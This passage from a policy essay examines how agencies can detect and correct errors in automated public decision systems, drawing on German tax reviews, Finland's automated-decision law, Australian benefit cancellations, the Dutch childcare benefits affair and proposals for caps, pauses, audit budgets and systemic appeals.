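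North Rhine-Westphalia gave the random cases in some tax offices to special quality assurance teams. Bavaria's auditors suggested doing the same after concluding that efforts to make staff more aware of the issue had failed. According to Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025), the finance ministry rejected the idea in 2022 because there was no evidence from several states that such teams helped. The auditors pointed out that only one state had them. In 2024 the ministry reported that it had covered the subject in training and at a managers' meeting, and the auditors accepted that their concerns had largely been met. The follow-up gives no new figure for the quality of the reviews, so it's unclear what persuaded the auditors.

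Tax offices might learn more from fewer, longer reviews, which would give reviewers time to ask for receipts. At two hours each, 26,000 reviews take as long as 5,200 reviews of ten hours. If a tenth of returns are wrong, the smaller sample would raise the margin of error in the estimated error rate from about 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points, which seems worth accepting for more thorough reviews.

### Finland's rules on automated decisions

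Finland's law relies more on documentation. Suomen säädöskokoelma's *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023), which amends the country's information management law, took effect in May 2023 and gave agencies 18 months to make existing systems comply. Before using a system, an agency must document the system's rules clearly enough to show that they are lawful. A named person must check and approve the documents, and the agency must publish its decision to use the system.

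The agency must then monitor whether the decisions are correct. If it finds a fault that could affect outcomes, it must act without delay and record the fault, its effects and the remedy. It must also be able to show, for at least five years, which rules decided each case and where a person took part. This last duty could be the most valuable for people with small losses, because the agency can use these records to find everyone affected by a faulty rule.

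The Act doesn't require random checks, and it sets no error rate at which a system must stop. Agencies must record their errors but don't have to publish them, so outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the law is working. The requirement for lawful documentation might have helped in the Australian case, but only if somebody had reread the documents when the statute changed.

The definition of an automated decision also leaves a gap. PRH, the Finnish patent and registration office, explains that software which drafts a decision for an officer falls outside the rules. The rules would therefore not cover a system even if the officer approved its drafts in seconds. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, says it automates only decisions that need no individual judgement, doesn't use learning AI for them, and gives every request for review to an official. Those are sensible limits,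 but a request for review still depends on somebody noticing the error. The University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers* describes that problem in its title, and criticises Finnish automation for leaving out the citizens' perspective.

### Caps, pauses and budgets

A cap on new decisions limits how much damage an error can do before somebody finds it. HMRC opened about 9,800 child benefit enquiries in the two busiest weeks of October 2025. A cap of 500 a week would have limited that to 1,000. HMRC later restarted the enquiries at 50 a week. An agency could raise its cap in steps, checking a sample of decisions before each increase.

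Caps work best for errors that are common and present from the start. At 500 decisions a week, a pathway that handles one case in 2,000 will be used about once a month, so its faults could go unnoticed through every stage of the rollout. The Australian error began almost four years after the system's launch. To catch it, a cap would have had to apply again whenever the law, the software or a data source changed, at least to the affected decisions.

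After the rollout, a duty to pause could take over. Suppose an agency re-examines 200 random decisions a month and must pause the system if 12 or more are wrong. A system with a true error rate of 10 per cent would trigger the pause about 98 per cent of the time in the first month, and one with an error rate of 3 per cent only about 2 per cent. Over a year, however, the better system would have a one in five chance of an unnecessary pause. The betting method used for complaints could reduce this problem, since it allows for repeated checks.

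Stopping a whole benefit system would usually do more harm than the error. If the DWP had suspended Universal Credit because the system was counting some people's wages twice, millions of households would have gone without their payments. The duty should therefore be to stop refusals, cuts and debts on the faulty pathway while payments continue.

Australia's pause of benefit cancellations shows that even a limited pause needs planning, though it followed legal advice and wasn't triggered by an error limit. The pause began in July 2024, but according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, a Services Australia letter dated 7 February 2025 still warned a job seeker that the next missed obligation could end their payment. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations didn't mention the pause in its guidelines for employment providers until June 2025. Staff also had to pause the cancellations by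 hand, which suggests that designers should build in a way to switch off one type of decision. The department did set a demanding condition for restarting, saying in December 2025 that the cuts and cancellations would stay on hold until it could clearly demonstrate that the process complied with the law.

Checks also need funding that continues when an agency gets busy. The American audits of refused claims stopped in the spring of 2020, just as claims were rising sharply. A law could set aside a fixed sum for each automated decision. If a staff-year costs £50,000, the pathway audit costs £375,000, or just under 4p for each of 10 million decisions. At 4p each, 20 million decisions would provide £800,000. The audit would still cost £375,000, leaving £425,000 for corrections, which do increase with the number of decisions.

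Investigators can't be trained in a few weeks, even with extra money, so the budget would need to build up a reserve. Agencies might also try to shrink the budget by counting twelve monthly awards as one decision. Neither the German provision nor the Finnish law includes a cap, a budget of this kind or a limit that triggers a pause, so the case for all three rests mostly on reasoning.

### Correcting a whole class at once

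How easily an agency can correct a class of cases depends on what it needs to find out about each one. If software applied the wrong tax credit to a pension, the agency can fix the formula and rerun it, and the number of cases makes little difference. If the law required an official to use judgement, someone has to guess in each case what that official would have decided. If a wrongful debt cost a family its home, no agency database records the full loss.

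The Dutch childcare benefits affair produced many losses of the last sort. Parents have to apply for compensation, and close to 70,000 people did. The compensation organisation makes a quick first check, and from 2021 those who passed it received at least €30,000, whatever they had lost. It then assesses each file in full, and parents who think they lost more can ask for a further assessment of their actual damage.

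The flat payment reached people fairly quickly because officials didn't have to calculate each loss first. The full assessments were much slower, and in 2024 thousands of parents were still waiting for theirs. Some of this delay was hard to avoid, because somebody has to look into the circumstances of a job loss or divorce from several years ago. But it meant that parents who had already spent years dealing with the tax authority had to deal with another office for several more.

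Australia's unlawful cancellations should have been much easier to put right, since they affected only 964 people, most of whom lost four weeks' benefit. DEWR began contacting them in June 2025, eleven months after it had paused the cancellations. It reviewed every file, so nobody had to apply for the first review. It then offered compensation only to people it believed would have kept their payment if an official had considered their circumstances.

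By 1 December 2025 it had recommended paying 651 people a total of A$936,125, or about A$1,438 each. It turned down the other 313, of whom 54 sent in more information for a second review. People had to make a separate claim for further losses, such as the cost of a loan.

The Ombudsman found this process neither fair nor reasonable. The process required people to find information about events up to three years earlier, although the agencies had made the mistake. DEWR's first letter didn't explain when or why the cancellation had happened, and its final letter left out the amount of compensation. Almost a quarter of the people affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as homelessness, mental illness or difficulty with reading. The Ombudsman said DEWR should have helped them describe all their losses before it decided anything.

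DEWR reviewed each case individually because the government's compensation scheme requires an assessment of what each person lost. Paying all 964 people the average amount would have added about A$450,000, some of it for people who had lost nothing. That isn't a large sum for a national department, and it would have avoided hundreds of reviews. DEWR could have sent the flat payment first and assessed individual claims only from people who had lost more, roughly as in the Netherlands.

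This solution becomes harder to defend as the numbers rise. More than 300,000 people may have lost payments illegally, according to a *Guardian* article cited in the Ombudsman's report. Reviewing that many files at four hours each would take 750 staff-years, but paying everyone A$1,438 would cost over A$430 million. An agency could first examine 400 files at random. If nine in ten people had lost money, paying everyone would make sense, but if only one in ten had, the agency would need some way to identify them.

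DEWR's later compensation plan takes into account whether a person had earned too much to qualify or was receiving another government payment. Both facts should already be in government databases. Software could use them to sort most cases and leave the doubtful ones to officials, provided that a match in the data could lead automatically to a payment but never to a refusal.

### An appeal against the whole system

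Most of these corrections begin only when an agency accepts that it has a general problem. In an article in Psyche, Aziz Huq proposes a right that would force an agency to examine whether it has one. A person could complain that the system works badly without having to prove that it got her own case wrong. Reviewers would examine the system's error rate and whom its errors affect, and the designers would have to justify their choices against the best technology available. Huq would leave enforcement to compulsory audits or an ombudsman.

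Huq also thinks that individual appeals can make a system less accurate. In 2020, the International Baccalaureate used data to estimate the grades of 175,000 students whose exams it had cancelled. If it had allowed appeals, wealthy parents might have successfully challenged some correct low grades, while poorer students whose grades were too low didn't appeal. This is a reason to review the whole system in addition to hearing individual appeals, not to abolish those appeals, because someone with no money this month still needs them.

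A systemic appeal would let one person who notices an error start a review of every case it affected. In the invented example at the start, 10,000 people suffered the same wrongful denial and 144 got a correction. Any one of those 144 could have started a review of all 10,000 cases. The Australian child support error came to light after a single complaint, but nothing obliged the agency to correct the other 47,000 or so cases.

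Agencies would reasonably worry that every disappointed claimant would demand a full investigation. To limit the work, the reviewing body could start with 30 random cases from the same pathway, which would take about 60 hours, and go further only if it found at least two errors. Charities should also be able to bring systemic appeals, since they see many claimants and the people harmed may not know about the error. If no one has noticed the error, a systemic appeal won't help, and only a random check or a second system is likely to find it.

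### Cost, delay, privacy and gaming

Finance ministries may ask whether finding small errors is worth the money. In the earlier example of a rare pathway, 1,000 wrongful denials of £240 each would add up to £240,000 in the first year, less than the £375,000 cost of the audit. But the fault would recur every year until somebody fixed it, and the same audit would cover 199 other pathways and find overpayments too. A ministry that still thought this too expensive could check half the pathways each year, though some errors would then last a year longer.

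Extra checks could also slow payments. If an agency held every payment that its second system flagged, nearly 200,000 people would wait because of false alarms. It should pay first and check afterwards, and delay only refusals and cuts, where a short wait usually favours the claimant. Paying first will create some overpayments. Recovering them can hurt people on low incomes, so an agency might write off small amounts that its own checks uncover, as the DWP already does with most small overpayments.

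Privacy is a harder problem, because testing complaints for discrimination requires data about ethnicity or disability, and the Dutch tax authority's use of nationality shows why people might not want to provide it. But without such data, Dai and colleagues couldn't look for ethnic differences in the vaccine reports, because the public database didn't record ethnicity. As a compromise, a statistics office could hold the sensitive data and give the agency only the totals for each group. Random reviews also intrude on privacy, because reviewers ask people who have done nothing wrong for payslips and tenancy agreements. Reviewing a few thousand cases carefully, rather than 2 per cent of all cases badly, would bother fewer people.

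Outsiders could try to game the checks, for example by using chatbots to send in hundreds of similar complaints and push a group over the limit. The damage would be small if a flag only led to someone reading 30 files. Germany lets its tax offices keep the details of their filters secret so that people can't learn which false claims will pass. That is a fair reason for hiding the exact limits, but not for hiding how often the filter is wrong.

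Agencies have stronger reasons to game the figures, especially if a high error rate would stop their system. The veterans' board showed how much an agency can raise its reported accuracy rate by counting few faults as errors. An outside body should draw the sample and define an error before anyone sees the results. It could also slip in files with known mistakes to measure how many the reviewers catch. In the German example, this would have shown that reviewers were finding only two-fifths of the errors, and that the true error rate was about 10 per cent rather than the reported 4.
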